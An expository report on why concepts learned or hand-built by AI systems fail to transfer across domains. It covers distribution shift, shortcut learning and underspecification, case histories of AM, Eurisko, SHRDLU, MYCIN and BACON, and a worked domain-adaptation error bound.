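# Why Concepts That Work in One Domain Often Fail in Another: Evidence from Hand-Built and Learned AI Systems

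## Concepts, domains and what counts as a failure to transfer

To sort, measure and relate things, an artificial intelligence system needs internal representations of concepts such as "cat", "mass" or "is above". Programmers sometimes write these by hand, as definitions or rules. More often now, the system learns them through training, in which an algorithm adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the system's answers match a set of examples. Both kinds of concept can work almost perfectly in the situations their makers had in mind and fail elsewhere, even when a person would find the change easy to handle. Concepts can also transfer without trouble, and any explanation of the failures must account for those cases too.

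A small invented example illustrates most of the problem. A developer wants a program that tells cats from dogs. She collects several thousand photographs in which every cat happens to be black and every dog white. After training, the program labels all of them correctly, including some she held back for testing. Users then show it white cats and black dogs. Whether it labels these correctly depends on whether it learned to distinguish species or colour.

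### The terms

A concept representation is whatever in a system stands for a category, quantity or relation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives a hand-built example from physics, the variable m in Newton's law of gravity, which represents mass because a larger m leads to a larger predicted pull on other bodies. For part of a trained network to represent a concept, the same paper requires that the part become active when instances of the concept appear, and that removing or altering it change the role the concept plays in the prediction. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, adds that a representation must be able to misrepresent. The 2025 paper drops this condition, but it is hard to study transfer without it, because a state that stands for whatever triggers it can never be misapplied.

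*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) lists several forms that representations can take, including symbolic definitions, attributes with bounds, prototypes, sets of stored examples, and probability distributions from which one could draw new examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, points out that a learned concept does not have to match a category that people can name. The cat-and-dog program, for example, may have a unit for something like "dark furry shape" but none for "cat".

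A feature is a property of the input that a system computes and uses in its decisions, such as the darkness of the fur or the outline of the ears. Other researchers use the word differently. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues treat features, or "cues", as facts about the data whether or not a model uses them. In research on networks' internals, the word can mean a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations or a component of a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

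A domain is a set of situations with its own typical inputs and regularities: studio portraits of pets, say, or the pictures from a night-time garden camera. A distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data met in use. If x is the input and y the correct label, a shift has occurred whenever the joint distribution p(x, y) differs between training and use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides shifts by which part of this distribution moves:

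- In covariate shift the inputs change, so p(x) moves, while p(y|x), the correct label for a given input, stays put. A white cat is still a cat.
- In label shift the proportions p(y) change but each class looks as it did before. An animal shelter might hold nine black cats for every white dog.
- In concept shift p(y|x) itself changes, and the same photograph now deserves a different label. This would happen if the developer's client decided that "dog" should cover only working dogs.

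The type of shift depends on how one describes the input. If the input is all the pixels, the arrival of white cats and black dogs is a covariate shift. If a program has kept only the colour, it is a concept shift, because the probability of "cat" given white has gone from 0 to 1. The distinction matters in practice because, as *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) observes, a concept shift that leaves p(x) unchanged cannot be detected from the inputs alone, however much harm it does.

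Fur colour is a domain-specific feature here because it indicates species in the developer's collection but not in the world. A program that relies on it uses a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. Every shortcut depends on a correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations created by sampling, as with the black cats, from those that exist in the world, as with waterbirds, which really do appear more often against water. In both cases, whether a feature is relevant depends on the purpose. If the developer had wanted to sort animals by coat colour, the colour rule would be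 correct and a rule based on ear shape would be the shortcut.

The readout is the last step, which turns internal features into an answer. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, writes a predictor as f = c ∘ h, where h computes an internal representation from the input and the readout c maps that representation to an output. A program could compute both ear shape and fur colour in h and still call a white cat a dog if c gives colour nearly all the weight.

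Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit several. For example, a learner that receives only the outlines in each picture cannot learn a rule based on colour. Geirhos and colleagues attribute inductive bias to the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method. The term is more useful if it excludes the training data, because it is then easier to tell whether a failure comes from the data or from the bias.

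Transfer, finally, is correct use of a concept outside its original domain, with little or no further training.

### Why the training score cannot settle the matter

Suppose a species rule answers "cat" whenever the animal has a cat's shape, and a colour rule answers "cat" whenever the animal is black. In the developer's collection, every cat is black and every dog is white, so both rules give the same answer to every photograph and score 100 per cent. Keeping some of these photographs back for a final test does not help, and neither would adding a million more of the same kind, because any score that depends only on the answers to such pictures must be equal for both rules.

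Mucsányi and colleagues call this a diagonal dataset, because the examples fill only the diagonal of a two-by-two grid of species against colour. The task is then underspecified. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes this condition: both features leave a similar signature in the training data, so nobody can deduce from the data which of them the task requires. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the idea to the whole process that produces a model. If many possible predictors have nearly the same held-out error, and the process is sensitive only to that error, it will return an arbitrary one of them, even when a predictor with the right structure was available.

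The missing information is in the two empty cells of the grid, white cats and black dogs. On these animals alone, the species rule scores 100 per cent and the colour rule scores 0. Guessing would score about 50, so a score near zero suggests that the program is consistently applying the wrong rule. With all four combinations in equal numbers, one can mark the answers twice, once against species and once against colour, as Mucsányi and colleagues recommend. The colour rule then scores 50 per cent for species and 100 for colour, and the species rule scores the reverse.

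This test can only find cues that somebody thought to label. If all the cats, old and new, sat indoors and all the dogs stood on lawns, a rule based on furniture would get the same score as the rule based on species.

### Errors that resemble a failure to transfer

The colour rule does generalise, since it would put every black bear with the cats and every polar bear with the dogs. Geirhos and colleagues describe such errors as a failure to generalise "in the intended direction", as opposed to a failure to learn or to generalise at all. To establish such a failure, a researcher needs to confirm three conditions, any of which may not hold: that the system handles new cases in its home domain, that the input from the new domain contains the information needed for a correct answer, and that there is a correct answer.

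A program that fails in a new domain may never have had the skill in its home domain. If a program trained on photographs of black cats only memorised them, it will fail on new black cats too, so its errors on white cats are no evidence about transfer. A good score on unseen cases from the home domain rules this out. Researchers who use probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations) need a further control, because a probe may succeed by using information that was already in the raw input. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding industrial machines, compares probes on a trained model with probes on a randomly initialised one. If the probes do as well on the untrained model, their success on the trained one does not show that training produced the concept.

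Failures caused by noisy inputs can also be mistaken for failures to transfer. Heavy blur or darkness can remove information that any system would need, so black cats are misclassified as well as white ones. A sharp photograph of a white cat still contains that information. The pattern of errors also helps distinguish the two, because noise tends to scatter errors across labels, while the colour rule gives every white cat the same wrong label. Some cases fit both descriptions, and machine-learning researchers often have good reason to use corrupted images to test robustness to changed conditions. If people can easily read a slightly grainy picture and the program cannot, the grain has exposed a failure to transfer, just as the white fur did.

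Badly built tests can also mislead. Labels can be wrong. The new white cats may all be outdoors, so the grass could cause a drop in the score. A test can also overstate a system's ability if white cats slipped into the training set or if the developer kept adjusting the program until it did well on the test pictures. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test outside the training distribution should have a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution, and should be hard enough that most current models struggle. The last condition makes sense for researchers with limited time, but if people build tests where models struggle, the published record will contain more failure than ordinary use would.

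### Five candidate explanations

The simplest explanation is that the system relied on a domain-specific feature. The program learned to identify cats by the colour black, which no longer indicated cats in the new domain. Errors that change with the feature support this explanation. If the developer digitally recolours one photograph without altering anything else and the program's answer changes, the program is relying on colour.

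The program could make the same errors if its earlier layers computed something adequate for identifying species but its last layer, the readout, misused it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) provides a way to test this, which is to freeze every layer except the last and retrain that one on a small set in which colour and species are unrelated. If the program then answers correctly, the earlier layers must already have contained the necessary information; if not, the fault may be in those layers. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that when the misleading feature is very strong, information about the right one may disappear in the intermediate layers, in which case no readout could recover it.

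The concept may also have failed because the training data covered too little. The developer's photographs included no white cats or black dogs, so nothing in them ruled out colour. If so, adding both to the training set, with the same network and training method, should repair the concept for new animals as well as for the ones added.

When an unsuitable inductive bias causes the failure, the fault lies in the learner. Shape and colour fitted the photographs equally well, and the design of the system favoured colour. One can test this by keeping the photographs fixed and changing the architecture, the loss or the optimiser. If transfer improves, the design mattered. Repeated training also helps, because D'Amour and colleagues point out that underspecification shows up as variation in the new domain between programs that differ only in their random starting values. If twenty runs split between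 species and colour, the data did not settle the choice and the learner had no strong bias towards either. If all twenty use colour, the bias may be responsible, unless colour was the better predictor in training, as it would be if half the cats were out of focus.

The remaining possibility is that the concept has no settled meaning in the new domain, as when a cartoon animal has a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle. Ilievski and colleagues cite an experiment by the linguist William Labov in which the same vessel might count as a cup, a bowl or a vase, depending on whether the context suggested soup or flowers. This explanation would be favoured if competent people disagreed, or if their answers changed with the purpose of the question. More data would not settle the disagreement unless somebody first decided what the word should cover. By the standard of Geirhos and colleagues, such a case makes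 a bad test because it has no intended solution. It still belongs on the list because a system in use may have to answer anyway. AI safety researchers call a version of this problem model splintering.

A single faulty classifier could illustrate all of these explanations except the unsettled concept. Narrow data can fail to determine which feature the model learns, inductive bias can then lead it to a domain-specific feature, and the readout can give that feature its weight. It is therefore often useful to ask which single change would repair the system and what drawbacks it would have.

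### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories show that a failure happened in a working system, and often include the designers' own explanation. They are poor evidence of how often failures happen, because people write up striking cases. Several things also usually changed at once, which makes the cause hard to isolate. By contrast, the theorem about the two rules holds for any learner given a diagonal dataset, but it does not show that any real dataset is diagonal. According to Ilievski and colleagues, the main mathematical theories of generalisation assume that test data resemble training data, and no guarantees exist for the general case in which they do not.

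In a simulated world, the experimenter writes the rules and can change one while keeping the rest fixed. This makes simulation the best setting for identifying a cause, but it doesn't show whether the same cause operates in less controlled settings.

Giving people and machines the same test can show that an item is solvable and that its concept has an agreed meaning, which bears directly on the fifth explanation. The results are weaker evidence of how the item was solved. Geirhos and colleagues warn against assuming that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy, and describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

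Measurements in the field, or on data that imitates it, show how much performance drops under conditions that matter in practice. D'Amour and colleagues sort such stress tests into three designs. A stratified evaluation compares scores across subgroups, such as black and white cats. A shifted evaluation measures the average score on a new distribution, such as photographs from another camera. A contrastive evaluation changes one property of a single input and checks whether the answer changes, as in the recolouring test. The contrastive design comes closest to identifying a cause, because an average over a new distribution can hide which property lowered the score.

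Internal readings look for the concept inside the system, usually with a probe. They can establish that the activations contain information about species, which is necessary for the readout explanation, but Sevetlidis gives a short proof that it is not sufficient. Any predictor c ∘ h can be given a new representation (h(x), q(x)), where q(x) is extra information, and a new head c′(u, v) = c(u) that ignores the addition. Every answer stays the same, yet a probe can now read q. If q is the species of the animal, the probe finds species in a program that decides purely by colour. The same construction shows that correct answers alone do not reveal what the representation contains. To show that a system uses a concept, an experimenter has to intervene by removing or altering the part in question and checking whether the answers change.

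## Case histories of hand-built concepts

When a hand-written concept fails in a new domain, a researcher can read its definition and see what it left out, without the probes and interventions that a trained network requires. Most of the well-documented cases come from the 1970s and 1980s. The programs' designers wrote at length about what had gone wrong, and sometimes disagreed with what they had written a few years earlier.

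### AM and the concept of number

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the "Automated Mathematician", for his doctorate at Stanford in the mid-1970s. The program started with elementary concepts such as sets, lists and bags (collections that can hold the same element more than once). It was designed to define new concepts, find examples of them and propose conjectures, rather than to prove theorems it was given. AM kept a list of tasks in order of priority, and about 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb, added tasks to the list and carried them out.

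Each concept in AM had a short function, written in the programming language Lisp, that returned "true" for instances of the concept. Lisp programs are lists, so a program can cut up and rearrange a definition like any other data. Lenat concluded in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had really been an automatic programmer, since most of what it did amounted to editing Lisp code.

AM's most important discovery began with an edit to the definition of equality for lists. In simplified notation, the definition runs:

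```
EQUAL(x, y):
  if x or y is a single symbol or the empty list:
      true when x and y are identical, otherwise false
  otherwise:
      EQUAL(first of x, first of y) AND EQUAL(rest of x, rest of y)
```

The function compares the first elements, then the second elements, and so on to the end. AM had trouble finding examples of equal lists, because two lists made at random rarely match, so a heuristic proposed making the definition less strict. One way to do this is to delete half of the last line:

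```
SAME(x, y):
  if x or y is a single symbol or the empty list:
      true when x and y are identical, otherwise false
  otherwise:
      SAME(rest of x, rest of y)
```

Given (A B C) and (X Y Z), the new function drops A and X without comparing them, then B and Y, then C and Z. This leaves two empty lists, which are identical, so the function returns "true". Given (A B) and (X Y Z), it ends with an empty list and (Z), so it returns "false". The shortened function therefore tests whether two lists have the same length. Deleting the other half of the line instead gives a test of whether their first elements match. AM also produced that test, along with some useless variants.

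A heuristic called CANONIZE then searched for a function f that would turn any two lists of the same size into equal lists, so that SAME(x, y) holds exactly when EQUAL(f(x), f(y)) does (Haase, 1986, *Discovery Systems*). The function it found replaces every element with the symbol T, so (A B C), (X Y Z) and any other list of three things all become (T T T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers".

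Once AM had numbers, its general heuristics became very productive. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) describes one that takes a function of two arguments, f(x, y), and defines g(x) = f(x, x). Applied to addition this gives doubling, and applied to multiplication it gives squaring. Another heuristic suggests collecting the inputs that a function maps to extreme values. The function "divisors of" maps a number to its set of divisors, and very small sets are extreme, so the heuristic suggests collecting the numbers with no divisors, with one, with two and with three. The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes. AM then restricted addition to primes, which led it to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

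Then the discoveries dried up.

### Competing explanations of why AM stalled

Lenat at first blamed a shortage of heuristics. AM had opened up new fields, such as number theory, but could not discover powerful new heuristics specific to them. It seemed simple enough to treat heuristics as one more field and let the program discover those too, and Lenat tried this in Eurisko, AM's successor.

At first, the edits that had turned good mathematical concepts into other good ones turned good heuristics into rules that were nearly always useless and often harmful. Under one of Eurisko's rules, for example, the program should try to split a list of tasks into about three if the list has grown to more than four times the average length. Deleting that condition, as AM deleted half of the equality test, would make the program try to split every list it has.

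Lenat and Brown drew a different conclusion from this in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). They traced AM's success to its representation. John McCarthy had built Lisp with deep ties to the foundations of mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp function often defines another meaningful mathematical object. In the terms used here, Lisp gave AM an inductive bias that happened to suit mathematics. Heuristics had no such relationship with Lisp, so the bias was useless in that domain.

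For Eurisko, Lenat therefore had to create the fit himself. He split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, for its conditions, actions, estimated worth and so on, so that changing one slot usually gave another sensible heuristic. He also had to separate meanings that English expresses in the same words. If the program records that the size of "ships" is "large", Lenat lists six things this could mean, among them that every ship is large, that a ship is large unless stated otherwise, that there are many ships, and that the entries about ships take up a lot of computer memory. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but a rule that depends on one gives nonsense when applied to another, so Eurisko needed a separate place to store each.

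Eurisko produced results in eight task domains, including number theory, three-dimensional chip design and the design of fleets for the war game Traveller. The journalist George Johnson reports that most of its opponents in a Traveller tournament surrendered within minutes. This success in a domain far from mathematics is evidence against the claim that hand-built discovery programs could work only on numbers. It is weaker evidence of transfer as this report defines it, because Lenat had first rebuilt the representation, "partly by design and partly by evolution" in his words.

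Other researchers wondered how much of AM's success came from the program itself. Stephen Wolfram had just built a system for symbolic mathematics when he first met Lenat. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), Wolfram recalls being sceptical and asking Lenat what he had put in and what he had got out. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected in *AM* that the program's techniques remained obscure, however impressive its performance, which left other researchers with nothing stable to build on.

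In a draft reply, Lenat (1982) conceded much of this. He accepted that his thesis had been sloppy in places and said he strongly agreed with the critics' moral, though he wished they had picked on somebody else's program. He admitted that the 243 separate rules in the thesis were more like 150 in the code, some of them very large. He also wrote that the passages his critics found most obscure, on how AM wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs, described a fundamental source of its power. His article with Brown, which appeared directly after Ritchie and Hanna's in the same journal, developed that idea into a theory. The theory may well be right, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because readers still could not tell how much each part of the program had contributed.

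Kenneth Haase, who reimplemented Eurisko at MIT as a program called Cyrano, thought the account based on Lisp was correct but incomplete. He counted one edit from AM's starting definitions to multiplication and only five to "divisors of", so a search that tried everything would have reached both. He thought the account still had to explain how AM came to have concepts, such as number, that made these operations worth noticing. In a follow-up paper, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argued that a discovery program can continue only if it can use each new concept as raw material for the next. CANONIZE did not meet this condition, because it recognised only a few ways of grouping lists, such as ignoring the order or identity of their elements. The numbers it produced were rows of identical Ts, which had no such structure left to exploit. AM used CANONIZE only once, to get from bags to numbers.

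Haase's diagnosis is the most useful of the three for understanding transfer, because it identifies a concept that worked in one domain and failed in the next. CANONIZE looked like a general method for turning a similarity between things into a new kind of object. Mathematicians do this constantly, for example when they treat all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 5 as one object. AM's version could do it only for lists. In Cyrano, Haase replaced the rows of Ts with explicit classes, such as the class of all lists with five elements, which the program could in principle group again. He expected this to lead to remainders and fractions, but as of 1987 Cyrano had not reached them.

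He also noticed that AM never had the full concept of number. It had only rows of Ts, and Lenat connected (T T T) to every collection of three things when he named the rows "numbers".

### Micro-worlds

Other researchers had chosen domains that suited their languages, rather than looking for a language that suited the domain, as Lenat did. These domains, called micro-worlds, were small and artificial, and left out nearly everything a person knows so that a programmer could write down all of the rest. The best-known micro-world program is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It accepted typed instructions in a limited range of English and moved simulated blocks about on a simulated table. It was impressive within that domain. When told to pick up a big red block, it could identify the block, clear away anything on top of it and lift it.

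SHRDLU could also answer questions about which blocks the user owned. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, pointed out in 1977 that the program tested for ownership simply by checking whether an object carried the tag "owned". Nothing in the program connected the tag with buying, lending or asking permission. This made no difference on the table of blocks, where nothing could be stolen, but it would in almost any other domain.

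Researchers at MIT hoped to make micro-worlds gradually more realistic and join them together until they approached the everyday world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this hope in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981), and again with his brother Stuart, an engineer, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). The brothers distinguish a "universe", a set of related facts, from a "world", an organised body of objects, purposes and skills. One can study a physical system in isolation and later combine it with others, because it follows the same laws either way. But the worlds of business or the theatre, they argue, make sense only against a background of human concerns that people already share, so each presupposes the everyday world and cannot serve as one of its building blocks. A micro-world leaves out this background by design, so joining many of them together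 gives a larger universe of facts that still lacks it.

A programmer who wanted to extend SHRDLU's concept of ownership to shops would have to add payment, and then receipts, refunds, gifts and theft, each with its own links to what people want and expect. Dreyfus gave a similar example in a lecture that survives as notes, *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (Dreyfus, 1998). His example was a rule that says, roughly, that a child who already has a certain toy will not want another one as a present. The rule is false of marbles, dollar bills and cookies. These exceptions have exceptions too, since a child may already have too many marbles, or the cookie may be a giant one.

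The brothers concluded that there is "no way" to combine and extend micro-worlds into the world of everyday life. They based this on about a decade of failed attempts and a philosophical argument that everyday understanding is a skill and may have no theory behind it. Failed attempts by a few laboratories cannot show that the task is impossible, so the conclusion depends mostly on the philosophical argument. The brothers directed their conclusion at programs built from explicit facts and rules. They thought neural networks, which acquire skills from examples, had become a plausible alternative again.

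*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is a long rebuttal of Dreyfus's 1965 paper and 1967 article. Seymour Papert helped to lead the work on micro-worlds at MIT and is often cited as Dreyfus's great opponent, but his rebuttal predates SHRDLU and so cannot be a reply to the argument about micro-worlds. Some of its objections still apply to that argument. Papert complained that whenever a particular algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable. He also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade without asking what a machine a million times larger might do. Finally, he objected to asking whether computers can play chess, yes or no, when some computers play it to some degree. One could likewise object to asking whether a concept transfers, yes or no, when it transfers to some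 degree.

Papert later wrote about narrow domains in *One AI or Many?* (1988), which appeared in the same issue of *Daedalus* as the Dreyfus brothers' article. He didn't mention Dreyfus, but he conceded that every successful demonstration of AI, with programs or with neural networks, had performed a specific task in a narrow domain, and that the field had looked for universal mechanisms when it should have studied how domains differ. He was just as critical of the neural networks in which the Dreyfuses saw promise, since their results also came from toy problems and nobody had shown that they would hold for problems of realistic size. Years of trying to prove what simple networks could and couldn't do had made him suspicious of anyone who felt sure about such matters by intuition.

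### Expert systems and the missing common sense

By the late 1970s many researchers had given up on joining micro-worlds and were looking instead for real domains that were nearly as self-contained. In such a domain, an expert system applies several hundred if-then rules, taken from interviews with specialists, to one kind of problem. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for serious infections.

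MYCIN did very well in its own domain. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu et al., 1979) compared its treatments for ten cases of meningitis with those chosen by physicians. Eight outside specialists judged the treatments without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of the Stanford medical faculty. This is evidence against the claim in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that the symbolic approach could not produce expert systems as good as experts, at least for choosing a drug from a prepared description of the patient.

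John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) gives an example from just outside that range. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, McCarthy wrote, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death.

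This looks like a hand-written, domain-specific feature. MYCIN in effect treated "the drug kills the organism" as the meaning of "the treatment works". The two usually go together for the infections its designers had in mind. With cholera, killing the organism is not enough, because the urgent danger is loss of fluid. The error could also be explained by gaps in the system's knowledge, since a rule about fluids would have fixed it. McCarthy's larger worry was that nobody could list in advance every such rule a program might need.

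Lenat came to the same view. In 1987 he and Edward Feigenbaum, a leading advocate of expert systems, offered yet another explanation of why AM and Eurisko had stalled: the programs lacked most of what everybody knows. By then he had started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand in formal logic, and he worked on it until his death in 2023.

Cyc showed that people can encode common sense on a large scale, in tens of millions of statements from which programs can draw inferences. Its builders could not keep so many statements consistent, so they divided them into "microtheories", contexts within which a statement holds. Microtheories directly address the problem of concepts that hold in only one domain, since "Vampires do not exist" can stand in one context and "Dracula is a vampire" in another without contradiction. But a program in a new situation still has to choose the right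 context, and that choice is much of what makes transfer difficult.

It is much less clear whether the added knowledge fixed the brittleness of expert systems. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would come to learn mostly by reading, but it did not do so on anything like his schedule. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. A good test of Lenat's diagnosis would compare a system like MYCIN with and without Cyc attached, on patients outside MYCIN's usual range.

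### Inputs that already contain the answer

The physicians who tested MYCIN gave it a tidy description of each patient. *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, 1992) argued that a great deal of AI research depended on this kind of help. One program it criticized was BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others, which rediscovered scientific laws, including Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

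BACON combines columns of numbers until it finds a combination that is constant, which it treats as a law. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. For example, three imaginary planets might have distances D from the sun of 1, 4 and 9, and orbital periods P of 1, 8 and 27. D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P, which gives 1, 1/2 and 1/3. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet, and the program stops.

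Kepler took years to find his third law of planetary motion. He had to work out that distance and period were the quantities to compare, and he pursued other ideas along the way, including one that fitted the planets' orbits around the regular solids. The program BACON received only those two columns of data. Critics concluded that the people who prepared its input had already done the hardest part.

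They thought this mattered because no single description of a thing suits every purpose. Comparing DNA to a zipper requires thinking of it as two strands that separate, while comparing it to a program's source code requires thinking of it as stored instructions. A programmer who knows which comparison is coming can write the appropriate description. A program that has only the zipper description will fail at the source code comparison, however well it reasons.

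BACON's designers could answer that they meant to explain one stage of discovery, the step from data to law, and that scientists often divide a problem into parts. Qin and Simon reported in 1990 that some students also found Kepler's law when given only the two columns of figures. This result supports BACON as a model of that stage, but it also suggests that a different stage is the difficult one.

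In *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) gave a fuller defence of another of the critics' targets, the structure-mapping engine, which finds analogies by matching the relations in two descriptions. They argued that matching is a general process that one can study separately from how the descriptions arise, and that their engine had worked on descriptions from many domains, including some that other programs had generated. They also made the same charge against Copycat, a program from Hofstadter's own group, which builds its own descriptions as it runs but handles only analogies between strings of letters, using concepts that its programmers wrote for that purpose.

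Both sides seem to have a point. A matching process can be general even when the descriptions it receives are not, and a score for the whole system does not measure the two separately. The critics' point is more troubling for transfer, because the person who chose the right columns for BACON is not there to choose them in a new domain.

### An experiment nobody ran

The same difficulty affects the whole dispute about AM. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to a mailing list, Dietterich (1987) complained that Lenat had given three explanations of AM's success and failure, based on its heuristics, its representation and its lack of everyday knowledge, and that nobody had rigorously tested any of them. He proposed a fourth explanation that contradicted all three. He argued that AM succeeded because its ways of combining concepts led to a space already dense with interesting mathematics, so neither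 the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. As evidence he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operators rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more by brute force, without altering the internal definition of any starting concept.

Shen's result shows that a program can reach many of AM's concepts without editing Lisp, but not that AM reached them that way. Shen also chose his operators knowing which concepts AM had found. Comparisons between Lenat's own programs are also confounded. Between AM and Eurisko, he changed the domains, the heuristics and the representation language. In Cyrano, both the representation and the method of forming concepts were different.

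One could settle more of this by rewriting AM's starting concepts in a language with no special relationship to mathematics, keeping the concepts themselves and the heuristics the same, and counting how many useful concepts came out. The number should fall sharply if Lenat and Brown were right, and hardly change if Dietterich was. For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could easily have tried this, but White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes finding both programs in public archives, and seveno4, in *EURISKO*, gives instructions for running Eurisko on a modern computer. Anyone running the experiment would still have to decide what counts as the same edit in another language, because "Delete half of the last line" is an edit to Lisp code.

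## Theory: why a learner may settle on features that hold only in its training domain

A reader can see which half of the line is missing from AM's definition of equality, but a trained classifier's definition isn't written down, so we have to ask why training would produce one that holds in only one domain. The black cats and white dogs showed part of the reason, which is that data that fit two rules equally well give no basis for choosing between them. Most real collections contain a few exceptions, such as white cats, but theoretical work since the 2000s explains why these often aren't enough to rule out the shortcut. Sometimes the shortcut is the best rule by the standard used in training, and sometimes a better rule exists but the training method doesn't find it.

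### When the shortcut is the best rule

A standard example in this literature is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Suppose the two animals are equally common and the classifier can use two cues. The animal's shape matches the label in 90 per cent of photographs in every domain, the rest being too distant or too awkwardly posed. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the label in 95 per cent of the training photographs but only 5 per cent of those in a new domain, where cows live in the desert and camels in meadows. Given the label, the cues are independent, so an awkwardly posed cow is no more likely than any other cow to stand on sand. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of photographs of each kind:

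| Shape cue | Background cue | Training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 9.5% |

The choice of cue affects the classifier's answer only when the cues disagree, which happens in 14 per cent of the training photographs. The background is right in about 68 per cent of those cases (9.5 of the 14 percentage points). The best rule for the training data is therefore to always follow the background. This rule scores 95 per cent in training but 5 per cent in the new domain, whereas following shape would have scored 90 per cent in both.

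Choosing the background is correct by the training standard. More photographs from the same domain or a better training algorithm would only make the learner more certain to choose it. Results on held-out photographs would also support that choice, which makes this case worse than that of the black cats, where the test score gave no evidence either way.

The outcome also depends on a small difference in accuracy between the cues. If the shape cue were right 96 per cent of the time, the best training rule would follow shape instead, and the score in the new domain would rise from 5 per cent to 96. Anything that makes the intended feature slightly harder to read in training, such as low resolution, can therefore greatly lower the score in a new domain.

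### What a training score can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how badly a rule can do when it moves from a source domain, where it was trained, to a target domain. For any rule h in the set of rules the learner may choose from:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The errors are the probabilities that h gives the wrong label in each domain. The divergence d measures how differently the two domains look to the learner. To find it, take any two rules in the set, work out how often they disagree with each other in the source and in the target, and subtract. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules produces. The last term, λ, is the joint error of the best single rule, meaning the smallest total one can get by adding a rule's source error to its target error.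 (The full theorem has a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.)

Suppose the learner can choose only between the shape rule and the background rule. The two rules give different answers on 0.14 of the training photographs and 0.86 of the new ones, and the difference between these fractions, 0.72, is half the divergence. The joint error is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 for the shape rule and 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.00 for the background rule, so λ, the smaller of the two, is 0.20. The bound for the background rule is therefore 0.05 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.97, and its true error is 0.95.

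The same numbers illustrate the proof. If the background rule is wrong about a new photograph, then either the shape rule is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The background rule's error in the new domain is therefore at most 0.10 + 0.86 = 0.96. The disagreement of 0.86 is the training disagreement of 0.14 plus the change of 0.72. In training, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 of the time. Replacing 0.14 with 0.15 gives a bound of 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.72 = 0.97.

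For the shape rule, however, the bound is 0.10 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 1.02. No error can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, although the shape rule's true error is only 0.10. A large bound shows that a rule might fail in the new domain, but it is a poor guide to which rule will.

The bound is more useful for separating what a developer can measure from what she has to assume. She can estimate the source error from her labelled photographs, and the divergence by running both rules on unlabelled photographs from the new domain and counting how often they disagree. A rise in disagreement from 14 to 86 per cent would be a clear warning. But λ depends on the correct labels in the new domain, which she doesn't have.

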